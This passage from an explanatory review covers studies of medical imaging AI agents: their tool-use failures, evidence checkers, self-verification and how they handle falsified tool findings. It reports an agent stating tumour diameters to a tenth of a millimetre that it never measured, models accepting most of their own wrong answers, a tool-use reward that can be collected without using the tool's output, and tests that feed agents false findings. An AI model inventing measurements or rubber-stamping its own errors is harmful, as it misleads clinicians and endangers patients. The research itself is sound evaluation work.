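With exact tools, Qwen3.5-9B still failed about half of the questions. Chen and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. On 17–18% of all questions, the agent looped until it reached the limit of eight steps. On about 25%, it called suitable tools and received correct values but drew the wrong conclusion. On about 9%, it answered after too few tool calls. Malformed calls were very rare.

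By these shares, reasoning caused about half of the failures and loops caused a third. A later passage in the same analysis gives almost equal figures, 37% for reasoning and 38% for loops. In both versions, the agent knew how to call the tools, and much of its difficulty was in deciding what to call next and what the results meant.

A typical loop began with a question about portal hypertension (high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver). The benchmark's rule needs the liver's density and the spleen's volume, and the agent had both after four calls. It then outlined both organs again, measured the liver's volume, which the rule doesn't use, and ran out of steps without answering. However, the question also mentions the ratio of liver to spleen density, and the agent obtained the spleen's density only on its last call.

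The reasoning failures are harder to notice, because the agent gives a confident answer based on real measurements. In 44% of them it misapplied a threshold, for instance by reversing the direction of the comparison. In 28% it made a mistake in the arithmetic. One example concerns tumour burden, the share of an organ's volume that consists of tumour:

$$\text{tumour burden} = \frac{\text{tumour volume}}{\text{organ volume}} \times 100$$

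A patient with 49.3 cm³ of tumour in a liver of 2,847.3 cm³ has a tumour burden of 1.73%. The agent sometimes subtracted one volume from the other instead of dividing. A simple check for negative percentages would catch that error, but not a reversed threshold.

When the agent made too few calls, it most often (in 56% of these failures) outlined the organ, looked at the number of voxels in the outline and answered without calling the measuring tool. A voxel is a three-dimensional pixel, and its size differs between scans. An outline of 100,000 voxels, each 0.7 by 0.7 mm across, has a volume of 49 cm³ if the slices are 1 mm thick and 245 cm³ if they are 5 mm thick. Slices in this collection range from 0.5 to 5 mm. The shortcut does work for some yes-or-no questions, because any voxels mean that the tumour is there, and this may be partly why the agent uses it. The shortcut accounts for roughly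 5% of all questions.

### What training changes

Loops and skipped steps are fairly easy to fix with training. Chen and colleagues took the 4-billion-parameter reasoner from *Meissa*, which also fell into loops with the MedRAX tools, and trained it on 20,000 worked examples. Each example shows which tools to call, in which order, and how to calculate the answer from the results. Accuracy with exact tools rose from 46.0% to 63.8%, and the share of questions on which the agent hit the step limit fell from 23.2% to 0.3%. On the medical reasoning questions, the agent looked up the clinical criteria 90% of the time, up from 11%.

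Accuracy was higher when the examples spelled out the calculation with the patient's numbers. It reached only 56.0% when they instead used a general sentence about comparing values to a threshold.

According to Chen and colleagues, 65% of the failures that remain after training are reasoning failures, in which the agent has all the necessary information and still reaches the wrong conclusion. The exact figure is doubtful, because the same sentence in their paper also puts reasoning failures at 28%. The 28% may refer to all questions rather than to failures, in which case reasoning would account for about four fifths of the failures. On either reading, reasoning is by far the largest category, and more accurate outlines wouldn't help with it.

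*MEDVISTAGYM* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports broader gains from a different kind of training. The agent answers questions about single medical images, including X-rays and microscope slides, using 15 tools for zooming, outlining, describing images and searching the literature. The researchers reviewed 100 errors per benchmark by hand for GPT-5 and for InternVL3-8B, a small open model. The models called tools at the wrong moment, chose the wrong tools, passed malformed arguments and reasoned incorrectly about tool outputs. After the researchers trained InternVL3-8B and gave it the same questions again, most of the tool errors and the reasoning errors fell substantially.

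This comparison favours the trained model because it includes only questions that a model had previously got wrong. It excludes questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong. The overall scores are more informative. Across six sets of questions, InternVL3-8B averaged 54.7% without tools, 38.9% with tools but no training, and 63.1% with both.

Training therefore more than recovered the accuracy lost when the tools were added. But about three quarters of the final gain over the model without tools comes from one question set, SLAKE, where accuracy rose from 43% to 81%. On VQA-RAD, another radiology set, the trained agent scored slightly lower than the original model without tools (70.8% against 72.9%). Both sets also supplied training data.

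Lu and colleagues trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches and receives a reward for good ones. It earns an extra reward for using a tool if the final answer is correct. This extra reward does not depend on whether the tool's output was correct or whether the answer relied on it, so a model that calls a useless tool, ignores its output and guesses correctly receives the full reward. The worked examples in DeepTumorVQA are stricter because they specify the correct steps, but someone has to write down the right procedure for every type of question.

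### A good outline replaced by a bad one

All of these agents receive clean answers from purpose-built tools. But in a hospital, measuring a tumour means finding it among hundreds of slices and using the same viewing software people use. *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent operate such software, including the scan viewer 3D Slicer, and a benchmark built on that system. The system records every action, its arguments and the state of the viewer afterwards.

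The benchmark gives each answer two scores. The task score counts correct answers, and the strict score counts them only if the agent also supplies correct evidence, such as a point that lies inside the tumour. On scans of lung cancer patients, GPT-5.5 had a task score of 0.55 and a strict score of 0.03. T stage depends largely on the size of the tumour. GPT-5.5 gave the correct stage in half of the cases but marked a point inside the tumour in only 7%. Some of the misses may have been narrow, since lung tumours can be small, but most of the correct stages are very unlikely to have come from measuring the tumour. On MRI scans of large brain tumours, the two scores were much closer (0.71 and 0.66).

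Access to a segmentation model named VISTA3D helped. With it, the share of lung cases in which Gemini 3.1 Pro marked a point inside the tumour rose from 21% to 48%, and its strict score rose from 0.14 to 0.22. But one of the recorded runs shows how an agent can waste a correct output:

1. The agent asks VISTA3D to find a lung tumour. The centre of the resulting outline is about 2 mm from the centre of the real tumour.

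2. The agent discards this outline, moves to a slice about 13 cm lower and picks a point there by eye.

3. It sends that point to VISTA3D as a hint, and VISTA3D returns an outline around it.

4. The agent reports the centre of the new outline as the location of the tumour. This is more than 20 cm from the real one and apparently on the other side of the chest.

The agent gave five answers about the tumour, and only the grade was correct. VISTA3D had built the second outline around the point that the agent supplied, so the outline gave the agent no independent evidence. The box in the teratoma case had the same weakness, but the remedy is clearer here. The software could keep the earlier outline and require the agent to explain a jump of 20 cm, or at least give less weight to an outline that began with the agent's guess.

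### Millimetres from a box on the screen

In another run, the agent had to compare two MRI scans of a patient with a brain tumour. Brain tumours have their own rules, known as RANO, which call for multiplying two perpendicular diameters of each tumour and adding up the products. A rise of at least 25% in this total means progression, and a fall of at least 50% can mean a partial response.

The agent marked a box on each scan. The two boxes had identical screen coordinates, although the scans came from different dates and the agent had chosen a different slice on each. The software converted the boxes into positions in the patient's body. The agent then reported that the tumour had grown from 13.5 × 12.3 mm to 18.3 × 19.9 mm. It calculated that the product of the diameters had risen by 119%, from 166 to 364 mm², and concluded that the disease had progressed, when the patient had actually had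 a partial response.

The multiplication, the percentage and the application of the rule are all correct, but nobody had measured the tumour. The agent had no outline of it, hadn't aligned the two scans and hadn't used a measuring tool. The log contains only a centre point for each box until the final reasoning, where diameters appear to a tenth of a millimetre. A reader who sees only the report would probably take them for real measurements, since real ones look the same. Software could prevent this by accepting a diameter only if it came from a measuring tool and was linked to the outline used to measure it.

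### The same case, ten times

To compare two scans properly, an agent first has to line them up so that the same anatomy overlaps, which radiologists call registration. In 3D Slicer, the agent computes the alignment, applies it to the later scan, and then overlays the two scans to check the result.

The developers ran the same case ten times with identical inputs, and the agent completed all three steps in only three runs. In several others it aligned the scans but never checked the overlay, and in some it overlaid a follow-up scan that it hadn't aligned. With only ten runs, the true completion rate for this case could be from about 7% to 65%, and other cases might be easier or harder. Access to registration also did little to improve the benchmark scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's task score on the brain tumour comparisons fell by 0.01, Gemini 3 Flash's fell by 0.05 and a Qwen model's rose by 0.03.

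A run can also go wrong after the alignment has succeeded. In one run, the agent computed separate alignments for two types of MRI image. It asked the software to apply the first, but the software applied the second to both. The agent then cited aligned images of the first type in its explanation, while the viewer was showing something else. The agent's command was correct, so a log of its requests alone would not have shown the mistake. The mistake was visible because the system also recorded what the software did.

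Ten repeated runs of a segmentation task varied just as much. Some outlines covered large areas of healthy brain, others were small and plausible, and two runs produced no outline. When a rule compares measurements from two dates, differences like these can look like tumour growth.

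## Glaucoma screening: wrong measurements that overturn right answers

Glaucoma slowly destroys the nerve that carries signals from the eye to the brain. Early symptoms are hard to notice and lost sight doesn't return, so doctors look for the disease in photographs of the back of the eye. One of the main signs is a ratio of two lengths, which an agent can get from a segmentation model's outlines. A poor outline can therefore change the diagnosis, as it can for a tumour.

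Zhang, Catalano and colleagues, in the November 2026 preprint *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, measured how often a wrong measurement leads a reasoner to the wrong answer when it would have been right on its own. They call this evidence hijacking, and they built a separate checker to prevent it.

### The ratio and the tools that measure it

The optic disc is the bright round patch where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup is a paler hollow in the middle of the disc. As nerve fibres die, the rim around the cup gets thinner and the cup grows. The vertical cup-to-disc ratio (vCDR) compares their heights:

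$$\text{vCDR} = \frac{\text{height of the cup}}{\text{height of the disc}}$$

The photographs come from REFUGE2, a public collection made for a 2020 competition. *REFUGE2 Challenge* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) associates cup-to-disc ratios above 0.7 with a higher risk of glaucoma. *Normative Values of Retinal Nerve Fibre Layer Thickness* reports an average ratio of 0.47 and a maximum of 0.70 among 100 people in an African reference group. The cut-off depends on disc size. The Rotterdam Study, in *Incidence of glaucomatous visual field loss after two decades of follow-up*, used 0.69 for small discs and 0.76 for large ones.

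Suppose the disc is 100 pixels high and the cup is 60, which gives a cup-to-disc ratio of 0.60. If the tool draws the cup's edge six pixels too far out at both the top and bottom, the ratio becomes 0.72 and the eye looks suspicious.

Even a correct ratio isn't enough to diagnose glaucoma, because some eyes with the disease have no enlarged cup and some healthy eyes have large cups. When Fang and colleagues ranked eyes by the ratio from specialists' outlines, a randomly chosen eye with glaucoma ranked above a randomly chosen eye without it 88% of the time on one test set and 76% on another.

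Zhang and colleagues used 400 of these photographs and three general-purpose segmentation models. SAM outlines objects in images of any kind, MedSAM is its medical counterpart, and BiomedParse covers nine types of biomedical image. Each tool produced one vCDR per photograph, which the researchers put on a "card". The reasoner was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave it both the photograph and the cards, and did not train it further.

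### 178 right answers turned wrong

When the reasoner received all three cards, 178 answers that had been right without them became wrong. This is 44.5% of all 400 cases, so the share of originally right answers that became wrong must be higher.

Zhang and colleagues counted a card as erroneous if its vCDR differed from the specialists' value by more than 0.10. The reasoner's accuracy was 0.83 with no erroneous cards, 0.61 with one, and below 0.5 with two or three.

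The length of the input can't explain this fall, because every case had exactly three cards. Difficult photographs might, since a blurred image could mislead both the tools and the reasoner. But the researchers also ran the same cases in two other versions, one without cards and one with their checker. The version with the checker was up to 36 percentage points more accurate than the version with all cards, and it stayed within 7 points of the version without cards. In the worst group, the reasoner would therefore have been at least 29 points more accurate without the cards.

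The reasoner still correctly answered 61% of the cases with one erroneous card, so the paper's description of it as unable to ignore what it reads is too strong. *ToolGate* (2026) found a weaker version of the same effect in agents that answer questions about general images. In 309 cases, the agent's answer was right before a tool call and the tool then returned something false. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). Another model did the labelling, so the exact share is uncertain.

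In another *ToolGate* test, the tool falsely reported that a visible object was absent. The agent's belief that the object was there fell to 0.14, compared with 0.99 when the tool's output matched the image. Prompting the agent to be sceptical raised its belief after the false report to only 0.46.

### Why the balanced score hardly moved

The cards barely lowered the main score in Zhang and colleagues' paper. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.636 without cards and 0.627 with all three. The number of eyes in each class explains how the score could fall so little when 178 answers were lost.

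REFUGE2 has two test sets of 400 images, each containing 80 eyes with glaucoma and 320 without, so one eye with glaucoma counts as much as four without it in a balanced score. The cards must also have corrected some wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many, but we can calculate a minimum. If all 178 right answers that were lost were for eyes without glaucoma, 43 corrections among the eyes with glaucoma would offset nearly all of the loss, because 43 × 4 = 172. Any other mix would need more corrections.

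The counts in this table are invented, but they reproduce the 178 losses and both published scores:

| | Without cards | With all three cards |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, eyes with glaucoma | 24 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Right answers, eyes without glaucoma | 311 of 320 | 133 of 320 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.636 | 0.627 |

This pattern would arise if the tools tend to draw the cup too large, pushing the reasoner towards "glaucoma" in every eye. The reasoner would then abandon many correct answers for healthy eyes and correct some wrong ones for diseased eyes, though only because of the measurement error. Nobody outside the team can confirm this without separate results for healthy and diseased eyes, but the breakdown by erroneous cards suggests that plain accuracy fell a lot.

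The difference would matter in practice because glaucoma is much rarer in screening than in this test. In AIROGS, a large screening collection that Fang and colleagues list, about 3% of the images show it. Suppose the rates from the invented counts held for 1,000 people, 30 of whom have glaucoma. Without cards, the agent would refer about 36 people to a specialist, including 9 with the disease. With cards, it would refer about 590, including 25 with the disease. Clinics would not consider these equally good screening programmes, even though their balanced scores are almost equal.

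### Usable information and the option to ignore

Zhang and colleagues explain hijacking with a variant of information theory. In the classical theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, although a reader without the key learns nothing from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) instead measures what a particular set of models, called $\mathcal{V}$, can get out of an input:

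$$I_{\mathcal{V}} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

Let $X$ be the extra input, such as a card. A model's loss on one case is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. $L_{\text{without}}$ is the lowest average loss that any model in the set can reach without $X$, and $L_{\text{with}}$ is the lowest that any can reach with $X$. The usable information in $X$ is $L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$.

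The definition requires optional ignorance, which means that for any prediction a model in the set can make, the set must also contain a model that makes the same prediction regardless of $X$. Usable information can then never be negative on average, because at worst the best model doesn't use $X$.

It can still be negative for a single case. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines the value for one case as

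$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log g'[x](y) - \log g[\varnothing](y)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the correct answer, $g'$ is the best model that receives the input and $g$ is the best model that doesn't. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.6 without a card and 0.3 with it. The card's value is then $\ln(0.3/0.6)$, or about −0.69. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.) A negative value means, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also notes, that the model would do better to ignore the input.

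The definition always uses the best model from a set, but an agent has one fixed reasoner, which is not replaced with a more sceptical one when a bad card arrives. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the reasoner has lost the option to ignore a card, so even the average value of its cards can be negative. A gate outside the reasoner can restore that option by keeping a card out of the reasoner's input.

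The best possible gate is therefore never worse than admitting every card or none, since both of those are gates too. But a real checker may be far from the best, so this result doesn't guarantee that it will do as well. The theory mainly provides a way to measure the damage from a wrong card, and doesn't explain why the reasoner gives the card so much weight.

### Seeing less or selecting better

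The measure is useful for judging filters. A filter that removes half of the cards might improve the answers because it removes the bad ones, or merely because the reasoner now has less to read. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues compare the filter with a random one that admits the same number of cards in each case:

$$I(\text{filter}) - I(\text{all}) = \underbrace{I(\text{random}) - I(\text{all})}_{\text{seeing less}} + \underbrace{I(\text{filter}) - I(\text{random})}_{\text{selecting better}}$$

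They ran this comparison on the glaucoma photographs, on chest X-rays that may show pneumonia, and on written questions from medical exams. The imaging columns give balanced accuracy:

| Cards the reasoner receives | Glaucoma | Chest X-ray | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.676 | 65.0% |
| All | 0.627 | 0.821 | 72.3% |
| Random, same number as the checker admits | 0.637 | 0.803 | 71.8% |
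| Only those the checker rejects | 0.659 | 0.579 | 69.7% |
| Only those the checker admits | 0.730 | 0.837 | 72.9% |

For glaucoma, the random filter does no better than using no cards, so nearly all of the gain comes from selection. On chest X-rays, random removal lowers performance by 0.018 because most of the cards are useful, and selection then raises it by 0.034.

The reasoner scored slightly better on glaucoma with rejected cards than with no cards, which is odd because the rejected cards should be mostly wrong. The difference may be due to chance, or to the effect described above, in which cards that exaggerate the cup help the reasoner find more of the glaucoma.

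Zhang and colleagues also predict how much a filter will gain from selection. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the filter admits card $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $\bar{a}$ be the share of the case's cards that it admits, and let $v_i$ be the usable information of card $i$ on its own. Then, averaged over cases,

$$\text{gain from selection} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})\, v_i\right]$$

Suppose three cards are worth +0.3, −0.5 and −0.1. Choosing one at random yields −0.1 on average, so a filter that admits only the best card gains 0.4 over random choice. More generally, a filter gains if it tends to admit the cards that help.

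The researchers tested the formula on 483 filters for glaucoma and 335 for chest X-rays. The rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was 0.86 for glaucoma and 0.75 for chest X-rays. The glaucoma figure is less impressive than it looks, because with three cards the formula is exact whenever a filter admits none, one or all of them, as the researchers' own checker did in 71% of the cases. The formula requires the correct answers, so a hospital could use it to compare checkers on old cases but not to judge a card for a new patient.

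### A checker that never sees the answer

The full system has the name context-independent evidence governance, or CIEG. It works as follows:

1. Software writes each tool output on a card in a form that allows comparison with the original input. For glaucoma, this means comparing a measurement with the photograph.

2. A checker receives the photograph and the cards, but not the reasoner's tentative answer or its reasoning. It scores each card and admits or rejects it.

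3. The reasoner receives the photograph and the admitted cards only. If the checker rejects all of them, the reasoner works from the photograph alone.

None of this requires training. Other systems learn over many cases which tool deserves trust, whereas this checker judges every card afresh. (A checker can also review an agent's proposed actions instead of its tools' outputs.)

Balanced accuracy on glaucoma was 0.730 with the checker and 0.636 without cards. Only 80 of the eyes had glaucoma, so the 95% margin on the 0.730 is roughly five or six percentage points either way.

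The checker accepted 87% of the correct cards for eyes with glaucoma and 76% for eyes without it. It also accepted about one in five wrong cards (19% and 22%, respectively). If its mistakes were independent, it would accept at least one wrong card in about half of the cases where all three are wrong ($1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$).

A checker given the cards but not the photograph still rejected about 70% of the erroneous cards. It may have rejected them because the three ratios disagreed or one was implausible. If so, it would do worse with tools that all make the same mistake.

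A card can mislead even when its measurements are correct. A healthy eye with a naturally large cup has a high cup-to-disc ratio, and a correct measurement of it gives no grounds for the checker to reject the card. How the evidence is shown also matters. *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (2026) drew the same outlines on the image in different ways, which substantially changed how the models behaved. Highlighting the right region sometimes revealed a finding the model had missed and sometimes led it to a false association. A system that managed how the model used this evidence raised average accuracy by 4.0 points on three sets of medical image questions.

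### Judging tools while answering

Most agents have no separate checker. In the common ReAct design, a single model calls the tools, reads their results and writes the answer, all in one growing text. With the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same tools, a ReAct agent scored 0.544 on glaucoma, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Three systems in which several copies of the model discuss the same cards scored between 0.586 and 0.650.

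Zhang and colleagues attribute the ReAct result to wrong outlines, which unavoidably affect the reasoner's answer once they are in its context. But the reasoner that received all three cards directly had the same wrong outlines in its context and scored 0.627, about eight points above the ReAct run's 0.544. Something else about the ReAct run must account for this difference, perhaps the longer text or the way the agent chose its calls. The fair measure of what the checker adds is therefore the increase from 0.627 to 0.730, not the increase from 0.544 to 0.730.

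The comparison also doesn't rule out improving the reasoner's own judgement. *MIRA* (2026), for example, describes an answering model that learns to recognise weak evidence and wrong tool use, and to look for better evidence before it gives a diagnosis. The ReAct agent was not trained to do this.

The separate checker is fast. CIEG took a median of 5.5 seconds per glaucoma case, while the discussion systems took between 40 and 120 seconds.

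### Smaller gains with better tools

On chest X-rays, the checker improved balanced accuracy by only 0.016 over admitting every card, and on the exam questions it added 0.55 percentage points. The tools were mostly right on both tasks, so there was less damage to prevent, whereas the large gain on glaucoma depends on tools that are bad at the task.

A real screening programme would probably use better segmentation models. Six teams in the REFUGE2 competition built models to measure the cup-to-disc ratio, and their average error ranged from 0.037 to 0.064. If those errors follow a normal distribution around zero, between 3% and 21% of the measurements would be off by more than 0.10, depending on the model. A checker would still have errors to catch, but a specialised product would be unlikely to lose 178 answers in 400.

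All of these glaucoma results also come from one small reasoner. A larger one might be misled less often by wrong cards, but it might also have more right answers for them to overturn, as the break-even formula suggests. The balanced accuracy of 0.730 is too low for screening, since it means a 27% error rate when both classes count equally.

### When a model checks its own answer

A simpler method would be to let the reasoner answer first and then ask it whether its answer is right. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, on five sets of medical image questions. Each model answered a question, then received the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh context and had to call the answer correct or incorrect.

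The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. After Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted a yes or a no, it also accepted the opposite answer to the same question in 63 of 68 cases.

To distinguish a bias towards a model's own mistakes from general leniency, the researchers also had every model judge the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 3.17 times as high if the answer was its own. If it accepted 40% of other models' errors, it would accept about 68% of comparable errors of its own. This model favoured its own correct answers about as much, so its bias may reflect a general preference for its own output.

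Hiding the earlier answer doesn't solve the problem, because a model that misreads an image once will often misread it the same way again. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and had the models solve the same questions again without seeing those answers. Only 125 of the new answers (8.3%) were correct, and about three quarters repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

CIEG's checker also works without seeing the reasoner's answer, but Jin and colleagues' evidence suggests that this separation wouldn't be enough by itself. The glaucoma checker probably works because it only has to judge whether a measurement fits the photograph, which is a narrower job than diagnosing the eye. On chest X-rays, where a card may simply assert a diagnosis, checking the card could be as hard as answering the question. Glaucoma is the only task for which Zhang and colleagues report how accurately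 the checker sorts good cards from bad.

A small experiment by Jin and colleagues supports the idea that a narrow, relevant fact helps. They asked five models to verify statements about where a marked region lay in an image, such as left or right of the middle. The models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts with no extra information, 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant.

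The researchers built a method called MirageCheck on this principle. It rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted. Suppose the accepted answer places a fluid collection on the left:

1. The model looks at the image and answers the question again without seeing the first answer, and this time says right. Then, with the image hidden, it turns the disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question, such as which side the fluid is on.

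2. In a fresh context, it looks at the image with only that question and records what it sees.

3. It then compares this record with the two answers, in random order and without knowing which came first. The original answer survives only if the record supports it.

Across all the question sets, MirageCheck accepted 40% of wrong answers, compared with 73% for plain self-checking. But the published averages imply that it also rejected 38% of right answers, compared with 16% for plain self-checking, and it needed about nine model calls per question on two of the sets. Self-checking was unreliable for all seven question types, including measurement and disease classification. None of these types depended on the patient's history or laboratory results, which would make checking even harder.

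Repeating the check can lower accuracy. Jin and colleagues fed each verdict back to the model and let it revise its answer up to five times. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with plain self-checking. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%, so the better check prevented the loss but did almost nothing to correct the original mistakes.

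## False findings fed to agents that had already answered correctly

The glaucoma reasoner answered with and without tools in separate runs, so it never had to retract an earlier answer. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, made agents commit to an answer, then gave them a false finding. They credit this design to *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026), which tracked whether language models kept correct diagnoses under pressure in conversation.

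The test uses 20 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a public set of radiology images with questions written by clinicians. It runs as follows:

1. The agent sees the image and the question, and its only tool is one for submitting an answer. It gives an answer, a confidence and one sentence of reasoning.

2. The researchers' software carries this commitment over word for word and introduces a false finding, made by negating the correct one.

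3. The agent answers again. No instruction warns it that the finding may be false.

The agent receives the false finding either as structured data from a tool it calls, named "analyze_image", or as a sentence in the prompt quoted from a radiologist.

Psychologists who study cockpit automation use the term commission error for giving up a correct judgement because of a false automated cue. Roy and colleagues measure the commission-error rate:

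$$\text{CER} = P(\text{final answer wrong} \mid \text{first answer right, finding false})$$

This analysis includes only cases that the agent had answered correctly before it received the false finding. On a yes-or-no question, a false finding always matches a wrong first answer, so if the final answer is also wrong, that doesn't show that the finding misled the agent.

### Four models, two ways of being misled

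Roy and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's Claude models, listed here from the weakest to the strongest by the company's own ranking:

| Model | Accuracy without tools | Errors after a false tool output | Errors after a false sentence from a "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.4% | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 13 of 15 (86.7%) |
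| Opus 5 | 72.2% | 1 of 13 (7.7%) | 10 of 13 (76.9%) |

The stronger models mostly kept their answers after the tool output, but all four models usually changed theirs after the sentence. In nine cases Opus 5 changed its answer after the sentence but not after the tool output, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally likely to change its answer, the chance of all nine cases going in the same direction would be $2 \times (1/2)^9$, or about 0.004. The difference remains significant for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 after a correction for testing four models, but not for the other two.

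The percentages are very uncertain because the researchers stopped after 20 of the 251 questions they had planned to test. One error in 13 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 36%. All the models come from one company, and Haiku 4.5 ran with a different reasoning setting from the others. The tool was also synthetic and returned the opposite of the correct answer, whereas a real classifier would tend to fail on difficult films.

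The tool column also includes cases in which the agent never saw the tool's finding. Every agent received the radiologist's sentence, but an agent received the tool's finding only if it called the tool. Sonnet 5 called it in 8 of its 15 cases, and the table counts the other seven as successful resistance. Without them, its error rate rises from 20.0% to 37.5%. The same correction gives 88.2% for Haiku 4.5 and 46.2% for Sonnet 4.6, and leaves Opus 5 at 7.7%. The corrected figures could also mislead, because Sonnet 5 may have called the tool mainly when it was unsure of its answer.

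With the false tool, accuracy fell below the level without tools by 75.0, 35.3, 15.0 and 5.6 percentage points, in the order of the table. Some fall was almost inevitable, since a tool that is always wrong can only confirm wrong answers and contradict right ones. But Haiku 4.5 fell strikingly far, from 90% to 15%. Even if this model answered correctly every time the tool was right, the break-even formula shows that a tool would help it only with an error rate below about 12%.

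Without the tool, the stronger models were less accurate than the weaker ones, so better image reading can't explain why they resisted the tool's false findings. With 20 questions, that difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

### Resistance or indifference?

Opus 5 may have resisted the false outputs because it relied little on the tool. It gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool returned the correct finding or the false one, while Haiku 4.5 did so in 4 of 20.

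This proves little for the 13 cases that Opus 5 had right from the start, because an agent with good judgement would also keep a right answer whether the tool's finding was correct or false. The five cases it had wrong are more informative, because an agent with good judgement would have changed its answer after the correct finding. But the answers differed in only two of the 18 cases, so Opus 5 corrected at most two of its five mistakes. Its accuracy with a tool that was always right was at most 78%, compared with 72% without any tool. Five cases are too few to settle whether Opus 5 weighed the findings or ignored them, but they fit the second explanation better.

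*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) treats this kind of indifference as a failure and names it "Result-Ignore". Its tools return values that contradict what a model probably remembers, and the model is supposed to use the returned value. Most of the 19 models ignored the result in fewer than 6% of the tasks that required a tool, though Llama-3.1-8B did so in 30%. The behaviour that protected Opus 5 from false findings would lower its score on this test. A benchmark needs both correct and incorrect tool results to distinguish good judgement from always accepting the tool's result or always ignoring it.

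Resistance to pressure from users is ambiguous in the same way. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (2026) compared six vision-language models on medical images and found that the most resistant one also hallucinated more than any of the three medical models.

### Fourteen models and three kinds of tool

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, September 2026) is a much larger study of nearly the same question, but without medical images. The researchers tested 14 models on three tasks: answering 418 factual questions with web search, summarising documents with the help of another language model (a sub-agent), and solving 300 arithmetic problems by running code. They let the tools work normally, then altered the part of each output that mattered for the answer.

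The adoption rate is how often the false content ended up in the agent's final answer after a tool had returned it. The override rate is the same figure for questions that the model got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. It resembles the commission-error rate, except that the agent hadn't already committed to an answer in the same run. These are the averages for plausible errors:

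| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

For web search, the override rate is more worrying than the adoption rate. All 14 models, for example, correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to "Albert II" after reading altered search results. A high adoption rate isn't bad in itself, since people use search engines to find out what they don't know.

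Agents adopted implausible errors less often, but they still adopted some. When the search results contained an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. In the arithmetic task, they adopted 56.3% of plausible errors that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. The agents evidently noticed some errors by their form, which is little help when a tumour diameter is wrong by a few millimetres.

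Errors also accumulated when agents needed two tools. In one test, an agent had to look up a fact and use it in a calculation. Average accuracy was above 98% with correct outputs, but when both tools gave false outputs it fell to 26.2% if a sub-agent supplied the fact and 19.8% if a web search did.

Yang and colleagues also tested newer models, giving 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and found override rates between 33% and 40%. Sonnet 5's rate was 33.3%, close to its 37.5% rate in the medical test when it had called the tool, although both figures are based on few cases.

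The advantage of stronger models in the medical test doesn't hold everywhere either. Larger models in Yang and colleagues' study generally adopted fewer false outputs, but not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that consult a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from items and the links between them. Stronger language models followed this tool more completely, even when they could have done better on their own.

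### Why the radiologist's sentence worked better

Roy and colleagues had expected the label to make no difference, because an earlier experiment had found that wrong advice misled doctors equally whether it was attributed to a human or an AI. The agents were misled more by the finding attributed to a radiologist, but the experiment can't show that the label caused the difference, because the two findings were also presented differently. The radiologist's finding was ordinary prose included in the prompt, while the tool's finding was structured data that the agent had to request. Two more conditions would separate these explanations, one in which a machine's finding appears as prose in the prompt and one in which the agent retrieves a radiologist's finding through a tool.

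Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, changed only the label. They took the written reasoning of two small medical models on VQA-RAD questions, altered one clinical detail, and presented the altered text as evidence from different sources. These are the shares of cases in which the model changed its answer:

| Label on the same text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
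| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| A senior radiologist's note | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| A medical student's note | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| The model's own earlier finding | 18.4% | 45.9% |

Neither model followed text attributed to a senior radiologist more often than text labelled "evidence". The position of the text had a much larger effect on LLaVA-Med than the label did. When the researchers inserted the altered reasoning as if the model had just written it, LLaVA-Med adopted the answer it implied in 73.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% when they presented it as outside evidence with an instruction to trust it. For MedGemma the figures were 61.6% and 55.9%. These are small models without tools, but the results make it doubtful that the word "radiologist" alone could explain a gap of 69 percentage points.

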